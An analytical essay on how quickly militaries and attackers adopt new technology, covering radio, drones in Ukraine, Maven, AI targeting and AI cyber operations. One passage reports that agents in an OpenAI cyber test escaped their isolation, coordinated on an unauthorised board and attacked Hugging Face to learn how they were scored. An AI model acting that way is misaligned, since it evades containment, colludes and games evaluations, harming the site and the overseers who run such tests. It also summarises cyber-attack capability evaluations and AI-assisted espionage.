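Radio took 26 years to come into widespread military use at sea and 50 in the air, counting from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888. British warships carried radio from 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. Aircraft got radio at the end of World War I, but it worked badly, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

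Resistance inside the military caused some of the delay in adopting new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Captains had made their own decisions at sea, and radio allowed officials on land to give them orders.

Neither popular writers nor experts foresaw which military uses of electricity would matter. Popular writers expected electric death rays, which never arrived. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who led American efforts to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Within about a decade, British codebreakers were reading German naval messages sent by radio. Radar, which also uses the radio waves Hertz discovered, became important only in World War II.

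Ding and Dafoe contrast this slow spread with the submarine, a weapon with few other uses. The US Navy acquired the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. But Ding and Dafoe date radio from a laboratory experiment and the submarine from a finished product. Measured from when a navy first had the equipment, radio took 14 years to become widespread in the Royal Navy, and submarines took 13 years in the leading navies. The paper's evidence therefore better supports the claim that militaries take a long time to adopt all the uses of a general-purpose technology. It does not show that each use of electricity spread unusually slowly.

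One of their examples also exaggerates the delay. They date the army's use of electric gunfire from the minigun, an electrically driven machine gun that American troops used widely in Vietnam in the 1960s. But that dates only one weapon, and armies had been using electricity for communications for about a century by then.

Their comparison of Russia and Britain is more persuasive. Russia's military worked hard to electrify, training scientists, sponsoring research and buying equipment. In 1904 its navy became the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But the country had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies, and it imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had just 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted unencrypted Russian messages, so they knew where Russian units were going, and they captured about 100,000 men.

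Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia fell behind simply because it was poor or its military was badly run. Submarines also demand money and competence but draw on a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. This suggests that a weak electrical industry was a particular handicap, although it is a single comparison, and Russian submarines also depended on German engines.

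Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting with the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They allow that technologies may now spread faster. The date also depends on which use of electricity sets the timetable, since the Royal Navy relied on radio only 26 years after Hertz's experiment.

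### How technology changes the ranking of great powers

The slowest changes in military power follow changes in whole economies. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output, and Europe and India had about a quarter each, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. European states occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land by 1914.

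In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain power by spreading a general-purpose technology more widely than their rivals do. He argues that this takes several decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out his historical cases and dispute several parts of the argument, and Ding replies.

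In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain spread machinery across many industries, helped by institutes where mechanics could attend evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding supports these histories with a statistical comparison of more countries. In the book, he judges the United States better placed than China to spread AI because its computer engineers are more widely distributed across the economy.

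Japan is the most useful test case, because a theory based on leadership in new industries would have predicted that it would overtake the United States. David Kang, a professor of international relations, objects that Japan was never likely to do so because its population was much smaller. He also blames Japan's failure to reform its economy, which grew by only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019.

Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its GDP per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. These figures must have been measured differently, because Japan had about half as many people as America, so 85% of the income per person would have made its economy about 43% as large. The 71% figure probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang's point about population is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests.

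Kang adds that China, with four times as many people as the United States, could match American total output with a quarter of American income per person. Ding answers that power also depends on efficiency, because a large, poor population uses up much of what it produces. One way to combine size and efficiency is to multiply GDP by GDP per person. By that measure, China would still score only a quarter of the American figure at the point Kang describes.

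Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, raises the more practical problem that general-purpose technologies are easy to identify afterwards, but governments have to choose what to support beforehand. Ding points to a method that counts how many different classes of patent mention a technology, which may give some early warning. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly object that Ding identifies effective training institutions partly by the fact that the technology spread. They also ask whether war and geopolitical ambition cause technologies to spread, in which case diffusion would partly result from a state's pursuit of power.

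Even if Ding is right about economies, military power may come later than economic growth. The United States had the world's largest economy by 1900 but kept a small peacetime army until 1940. It could then turn its industry to war within a few years because the factories and engineers already existed. Wide diffusion of a technology may matter most because it creates a reserve of factories and engineers that a government can quickly use to make weapons once it decides to.

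### Whether copying weapons has become harder

The inventor of a weapon does not stay ahead for long if rivals can copy it easily. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are so much more complex than earlier ones. Many scholars had expected globalisation and cyber espionage to make copying easier.

Their study compares the Anglo-German naval race of 1890 to 1915 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Germany had a comparable battleship in service by 1909, three years after Britain's Dreadnought. China put its first stealth fighter, the J-20, into service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and the Gillis doubt that the J-20 performs as well.

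Modern fighters have a huge number of parts that have to work together, more than 300,000 in an F-35 according to Horowitz. In *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine plane. They judged that China was then behind in engines, aerospace software and stealth. In War on the Rocks, they quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Spies can steal blueprints, but much of the skill needed to make such technology exists only in the experience of engineers and workers.

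Two cases a century apart cannot establish a trend, especially since Imperial Germany was one of the world's leading industrial countries and China started much further behind. A comparison of rivals at a similar level of development, across many weapons, would be more convincing. There is also some evidence against the trend. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy. It quotes a 2021 US Defense Department report that placed China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". CNAS (2019) likewise warned that China might match American military technology where the Soviet Union had failed to.

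The Gillis' claim would be in doubt if China produced engines and stealth aircraft as good as the best American ones soon after the originals appeared, although outsiders would struggle to confirm this without a war. The claim would also weaken if engineers found a way to recover unwritten know-how, perhaps by using AI to search through designs and test data.

Even if the claim is true, it may matter less than it seems. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley objects that many of the weapons that spread between countries, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master than stealth fighters. A state that cannot build a carrier can still buy missiles to attack one, and cheap drones have since given small states and armed groups more such options.

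## Drones and AI in the wars of the 2020s

Ukraine adopted small armed drones much faster than armies between the world wars adopted the tank. In August 2023, some observers still attributed 80 to 90% of the war's casualties to artillery, according to *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), a Military Times article by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Eighteen months later, *Engines of war* reports, the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, attributed 60 to 70% of Russia's damaged or destroyed equipment to short-range drones.

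The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. A pilot watches its camera feed and flies the drone into the target, where it explodes. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) dates the weapon's appearance on the battlefield to 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells.

Ukraine made 800,000 drones of all kinds in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Output therefore doubled about every ten months, almost as fast as American merchant shipbuilding in World War II. In January, the official plan for 2026 was 7 million drones, and TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* gives a later figure of 10 million. Independent analysts expected only 5 or 6 million, according to TechRadar's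 *More than any other country in the world*. All these totals count a small FPV drone and a long-range bomber as one each.

Estimates of drones' share of Russian losses are hard to compare because they count different things. RUSI's figure covers equipment, while the security council attributes 60% of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones alone. Zagorodnyuk wrote in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (April 2026) that drone units made up 20% of Ukraine's forces and inflicted over 80% of enemy casualties. He may be partial as a former Ukrainian defence minister, but ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a discussion with the American researcher Rob Lee, also puts drones' share of casualties at 80%.

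Official counts probably overstate drones' share of losses, because drones, unlike shells, film their own strikes. Units also have a reason to record every hit, because Ukraine's defence ministry gives them points for strikes confirmed on video, which they can exchange for new equipment (Gamereactor's *Ukraina sier at droner nå ødelegger over 80 % av fiendens mål*). Even so, drones have very likely caused more than half of Russian losses since 2024, so FPV drones took one to two years from their arrival to become dominant.

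### Why Ukraine moved so quickly

Ukrainians began by converting cheap Chinese drones, using ordinary components and open-source software. This saved years of development, because hobbyists and camera companies had already done most of the engineering. But it also left a weakness. Kasapoglu finds in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine still relies heavily on Chinese parts and materials.

Soldiers also helped to design the weapons. Zagorodnyuk describes units with their own workshops and stocks of parts, where operators modify the drones they fly. Good ideas spread through messaging groups, and the most competitive manufacturers stay in constant contact with units at the front. In the United States, by contrast, defence contractors often control the software and maintenance data that soldiers need to repair or change their equipment.

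Money reached Ukraine's drone manufacturers quickly, though buying was more centralised than its reputation suggests. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the central procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's forces received in 2025, mostly through direct contracts with manufacturers. DOT-Chain, an online system through which units choose their own drones, delivered another 200,000. OSW, a Polish research centre, counts 41 new companies in the industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. The sector lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion but earned over 4.6 billion in 2023 (OSW, 2025), so new firms had good reason to enter.

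Ukraine's strongest motive for adopting drones was survival. It was short of shells, infantry and combat aircraft, and drones could partly replace each of them. In Horowitz's terms, small drones required little money and, at first, little reorganisation. But armies outside the war have adopted them more slowly, so low cost and published lessons have evidently not been enough for rapid adoption. Zagorodnyuk says exercises in 2025 revealed a "shocking lack of preparedness" among NATO forces for an attack with large numbers of drones.

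### How long an advantage lasts

Zagorodnyuk reports that Ukrainian units and firms redesign their systems within months, sometimes within weeks or days. Replacing a whole army's equipment takes longer.

American guided rockets give a better idea of how quickly an advantage fades. They reached Ukraine in June 2022, and by August 2023 Russia was routinely jamming the satellite signals that steered them. Their hit rate fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023–24 and often to about 8% in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data given to RUSI researchers and reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. The rockets had therefore lost more than half of their original advantage within about two years.

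The contest over small drones has followed a similar course. In 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to jamming and other countermeasures (Forces News' *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones*). Both sides then attached some drones to long fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's commands without a radio signal. War Room (2025) reported that by October 2025 engineers were already working on ways to stop these drones too. AI guidance also helps against jamming, because it lets a drone steer itself at the end of its flight without the pilot's signal.

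Any hit rate from the first months of a new weapon is therefore likely to exaggerate its lasting value.

### Drones with AI guidance

Humans still pilot most drones in Ukraine for the whole flight. Manufacturers add AI guidance by attaching a module with a camera and a chip, according to *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The pilot flies towards the target and locks on to it, and the software steers the last stretch. Some modules can also recognise vehicles or soldiers and point them out to the pilot. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

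The main field study is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. According to Breaking Defense (2025), she found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. One or two drones could then achieve what had previously taken eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent, because a hit takes nearly seven drones on average at a 15% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%.

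The study relies on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled comparison. If the best units got the modules first, some of the gain would be due to their skill. One manufacturer's own claim is a smaller improvement of two to four times (Litnarovych, in *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*). A front-line pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with moving vehicles.

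Ukraine's defence ministry tested exactly that in September 2026. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes the rules. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Manufacturers needed two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven succeeded. If each attempt hits with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

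3p²(1 − p) + p³

This is 84% when *p* is 0.75 and only 6% when it is 0.15. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which fits Bondar's higher range and rules out the lower one. However, seven manufacturers are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the drones were not under fire during the test.

Piloted drones may also have improved since her study. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) gives a Ukrainian commander's figures for autumn 2026, when his drone units flew 435,700 strike missions and hit 188,145 targets. That is about 43 hits per 100 missions across many kinds of drone, though this is only a rough hit rate because one mission can hit several targets. If good units now hit with four drones in ten, AI guidance would less than double their hit rate rather than multiply it by five.

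AI guidance has spread quickly from a small base. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it made that year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). By September 2026, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones, and the armed forces were using over 70 kinds of AI targeting system (LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026)).

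Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Confirmed drone strikes of every kind rose 2.4-fold between January and August, from about 106,000 to 252,000 a month, according to the ministry's count in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the AI-guided share of strikes roughly quadrupled, but the ministry gives no starting figure for AI-guided hits, so the share could have risen from 1% to 4% or from 10% to 40%.

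Few of these weapons choose their own targets. Zagorodnyuk, who believes drones are revolutionising warfare, calls fully autonomous weapons immature and says most of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, but in a similar attack in December 2024 people had steered the robots by remote control. The Hornet, a longer-range Ukrainian drone, comes closer to autonomy. Its operators can send it towards an area more than 100 miles away, where AI finds and tracks vehicles (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Russia also uses AI in some of its attack drones, though Lee says automatic recognition still makes many mistakes (UNN, 2026, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*).

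### Maven, from pilot project to routine use

American forces have used AI mainly to find targets and pass them to the people who decide what to strike. In 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, set up a team that became Project Maven. The team first worked on drone video, because drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner.

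The Maven Smart System, the software that most users see, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and draws boxes around objects that AI has detected. An officer can select an object, compare the available weapons, send a strike request up the chain of command and later check the damage. One Pentagon official said this work had previously required eight or nine separate systems.

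The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco's team interviewed people who had built and used the system and watched an exercise of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. They found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the cell used during the invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many consider the most efficient in American history.

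The corps achieved this 100-fold difference in exercises, where nobody was jamming its communications or hiding from it as a real enemy would. The study does not describe its method of measuring performance, and two decades of better sensors and networks must account for part of the difference. The result is good evidence that a small staff can process targets quickly, but not that the targets are the right ones. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps' analysts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

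Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At that pace, human review could either slow targeting down or become a formality.

Probasco thinks Maven may be more of an organisational achievement than a technical one. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to end in military exercises, so soldiers could test each version and change their own procedures along with the software. At least 21 companies took part. The army was paying for complementary investment as well as software, which helps to explain why Maven took years to spread.

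Use of Maven has since grown quickly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months, which would mean about 80,000 by May 2026. In March 2026, nine years after the project began, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's budget.

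American forces used Maven in the war with Iran in 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* describes the strikes as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, because the number of strikes on the first day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in place, and planners can choose many of the targets long before the war starts.

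### Language models in military use

Palantir and Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to put Anthropic's model Claude on classified American networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CSIS cites press reports that American forces used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, and through another Palantir system in the early 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

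These reports show that forces used the model, but not what it contributed. Inside Maven, language models answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and help draft possible courses of action. An unnamed official at the US satellite intelligence agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but nobody outside the government can check this.

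Claude was reportedly used in an operation little more than a year after the Palantir agreement, far less time than Maven needed. This was probably because Claude could build on Maven and similar platforms, whose builders had spent years connecting the data, training the users and obtaining permission to run on secret networks.

The Pentagon has found it hard to replace an AI model it already uses. In 2026 it demanded the right to put Anthropic's model Claude to "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he couldn't simply turn on other models, because fitting one into a classified system takes a lot of work. SpaceX,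 OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their technology for classified networks.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for everyday work that started with Google's Gemini, and offered it to about three million military and civilian staff. That figure measures how many people have access, not how much they use it. Most of the work involved is routine office work, such as summarising documents, so any military effect would be indirect.

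### Israel's targeting systems

The evidence about Israel's systems varies in quality. The army confirmed in November 2023 that it used a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, to produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said that intelligence officers had previously found about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, while an AI system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. His figures are public but unaudited, and they do not show how many of those targets were valid.

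Claims about a second system, Lavender, rest on anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and some spent only about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Independent investigators have not had access to the system, so its error rate and the quality of the human checks remain unverified.

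Israel could find targets much faster than before, which let it bomb at a higher rate for longer. But the war in Gaza still lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025, and Hamas survived it.

### Have drones changed the course of the war in Ukraine?

Biddle argued in 2023 that new weapons had changed the war in Ukraine much less than people claimed. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 alone, and few people then called the tank obsolete. He also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, helped by drones that spotted targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per 100 shells, compared with about three in World War II and two in World War I. He saw this as a continuing trend rather than a sudden break.

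Stephen Biddle argues that weapons that would devastate an unprepared army achieve much less once armies adapt. Soldiers spread out, dig in and hide, and engineers learn to jam the new weapons. He attributed the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive to a traditional Russian defence in depth (SIWPS's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*).

Biddle's argument about adaptation has held up better than his estimate of casualties per shell. He wrote before FPV drones arrived in large quantities, and casualties per shell cannot measure a war in which drones do most of the killing. The estimate also uses Ukraine's count of Russian casualties without adjustment and assumes that artillery caused 85% of them.

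Zagorodnyuk replies that drones have changed how armies can fight. They can spot and strike almost anything that moves near the front, so Russia has largely given up massed attacks and sends forward groups of a few soldiers. Control of the air at higher altitudes no longer protects troops from drones flying below. Biddle could answer that this dispersion is the adaptation he described. The two disagree less about what is happening than about whether to call it a revolution, and the amount of territory that changes hands is a better test of military effect than that label.

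In 2025, Ukraine's forces filmed more than 819,000 drone strikes, but Russia still gained 1,874 square miles, or 0.8% of Ukraine. In the first ten months of 2026, Russia gained just 46 square miles, according to Institute for the Study of War (ISW) data in Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026). In November it gained about 7 square miles (19 square kilometres), according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that the Ukrainian group DeepState recorded a Russian gain of 54 square miles (141 square kilometres) in April alone, more than ISW's total for the ten months. Even by DeepState's measure, the advance had slowed a great deal.

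George Barros, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), attributes the change to midrange drones, which Ukraine did not have in useful numbers in 2025. Russian lorries could once drive safely to within about 20 miles of the front, but these drones now attack supply roads well behind it, leaving front-line troops short of ammunition and reinforcements. Russia had earlier used the same method, and its drone attacks on Ukrainian supply roads helped it to advance near Pokrovsk in 2025 (ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects*). Ukraine's choice of targets therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the number its drones hit.

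Other things changed in 2026 as well. In February Ukraine restricted the use of Starlink on Russia's long-range drones. Lee credits new Ukrainian techniques against small groups of infiltrating infantry, and Ukraine says it was inflicting more casualties than Russia could replace. Most of these explanations still involve drones, so the case that drones altered the war by 2026, about three years after FPV drones appeared, is fairly strong. The evidence that AI did so is much weaker. Some midrange drones, such as the Hornet, use AI to find targets, but nobody has published what share of the successful strikes depended on it.

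War Room (2026) argues that drones add tactical capability but do not influence strategic outcomes. That seems too strong if drones helped to stop a year-long offensive, though Russia still holds about 19% of Ukraine. In September, Ukraine attacked near Lyman after its drones had cut supply routes and hunted Russian drone pilots. Its armoured vehicles advanced in a way they had not since early in the war, and the Ukrainian commander said his troops had retaken 107 square miles by mid-October. Barros concludes that tanks can still advance despite large numbers of drones if an army prepares the way, which is close to what Biddle would have predicted. However, the attack relied on one of Ukraine's best corps and ample resources, and it is not yet clear whether other units can do the same.

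## Cyber operations, where software acts on software

Ukraine had to build millions of drones before they changed the war. A cyber operation, in which someone breaks into another party's computers to spy, steal or disrupt, needs no factory or fleet. The attacker produces software, the target is already online, and anyone with access to a better model can start using it the same day. Cyber operations are therefore where AI is most likely to have a short translation lag.

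Attackers also skip steps that slow other users down. A criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval or an insurer's cover, as a hospital does if it wants software to read scans on its own. He can also tolerate a failure rate that would make a medical device useless, because software that succeeds one time in ten is still valuable to a thief who can try a thousand networks. But defenders can change their systems in response, and a break-in brings no advantage until someone exploits it.

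### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Doubling every 8 months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

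Newer models then exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding in every attempt at AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to show how long a task the model can complete. AISI also caps how much text a model may process on each task, so the results understate what it could do with a higher cap.

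AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

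A harder simulation, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours. An attack with either model therefore costs about $10 an hour, far less than hiring a human specialist.

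Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

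### Espionage, crime and an accident

The best-known early case of deliberate use is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and reported in November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to target about 30 companies and government agencies and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. Claude's output sometimes included secrets that were invented or already public, so the operators had to check it. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outside researchers complained that it gave too little technical detail for them to verify it.

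Criminals were using AI too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many attackers take free software designed for testing a company's own defences and connect it to a cheap AI model. One such tool, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026 (TechRadar, *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*). The FBI says attackers have used it since at least August (Infosecurity Magazine, *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*).

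The NCSC says the attackers have exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools give them no ability a typical attacker lacked. AI has mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It is unclear how many people use such tools to attack others. The security company Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running them (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*), but some of these must belong to legitimate testers. Another company found about 1,500 copies of ARTEX online, only a tenth of them on machines that also ran a tool common in attacks.

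In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. The test involved about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR's investigation found that they exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack between 11 and 13 July. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Nobody had ordered the attack, and no state or criminal profited from it. The incident therefore shows that AI agents could break into a real company, but it provides little evidence of how quickly people put a new capability to use.

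### From first test to first use

Matching these events to test results gives a rough estimate of the delay.

| Capability or tool | First documented use | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First expert-level cyber task completed (April 2025 at the earliest) | Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Up to 5 months |
| 32-step simulated attack completed (April 2026) | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 (accidental) | 3 months |
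| ARTEX released (July 2026) | Malicious use, August 2026 | About 1 month |
| Zero Energy solved (December 2026) | None by early December 2026 | Unknown |

The delay from test to first use therefore seems to be a few months at most. But the tests and uses match only roughly, because nobody has shown that the spies needed expert-level skill. The delay is negative if measured from the 32-step simulation, because the spies began their campaign at least seven months before any model completed that simulation on its own. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, so the model did not have to manage a whole attack alone. Models can therefore be useful in attacks before they pass tests of full autonomy.

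Undetected attacks make the estimated delay too long, because the real first use may have come earlier. The NCSC says today's AI tools are noisy and easy to spot, so the known cases probably over-represent careless attackers. Late reporting also makes the estimate too long if researchers date an attack by its announcement. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October 2026 but confirmed it only on 19 November, after Politico had reported it (Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*, 2026). OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

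Other errors make the delay look too short. A laboratory may have had a capability for months before anyone tested it. The list is also biased towards capabilities that somebody has already used, and officials may blame AI too readily. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee that AI had enabled it, while his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026).

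First use is also only an early step in the translation lag.

### How quickly defenders can respond

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. AISI did this for its research platform and within two weeks found and fixed several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users.

Most organisations take much longer to install fixes. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once a fix was available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Mass attacks on such flaws typically became visible within five days. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). Few could do so without reorganising how they test and install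 updates.

AI can write some fixes quickly. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems repaired 43 planted flaws and took 45 minutes on average. But suppose a developer needs 30 days to write a fix and a customer takes another 55 to install it. Cutting the writing time to one day would shorten the total from 85 days to 56, only about a third. A published fix also helps attackers work out where the flaw was.

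How quickly developers repair the flaws AI finds depends largely on who maintains the software. Anthropic says its models found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks in early 2026, and Mozilla, which has paid staff and updates the browser automatically, had fixed most of them by late February. By contrast, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. That count was taken soon after many of the discoveries, but it suggests that AI can find flaws faster than volunteers and small teams can fix them.

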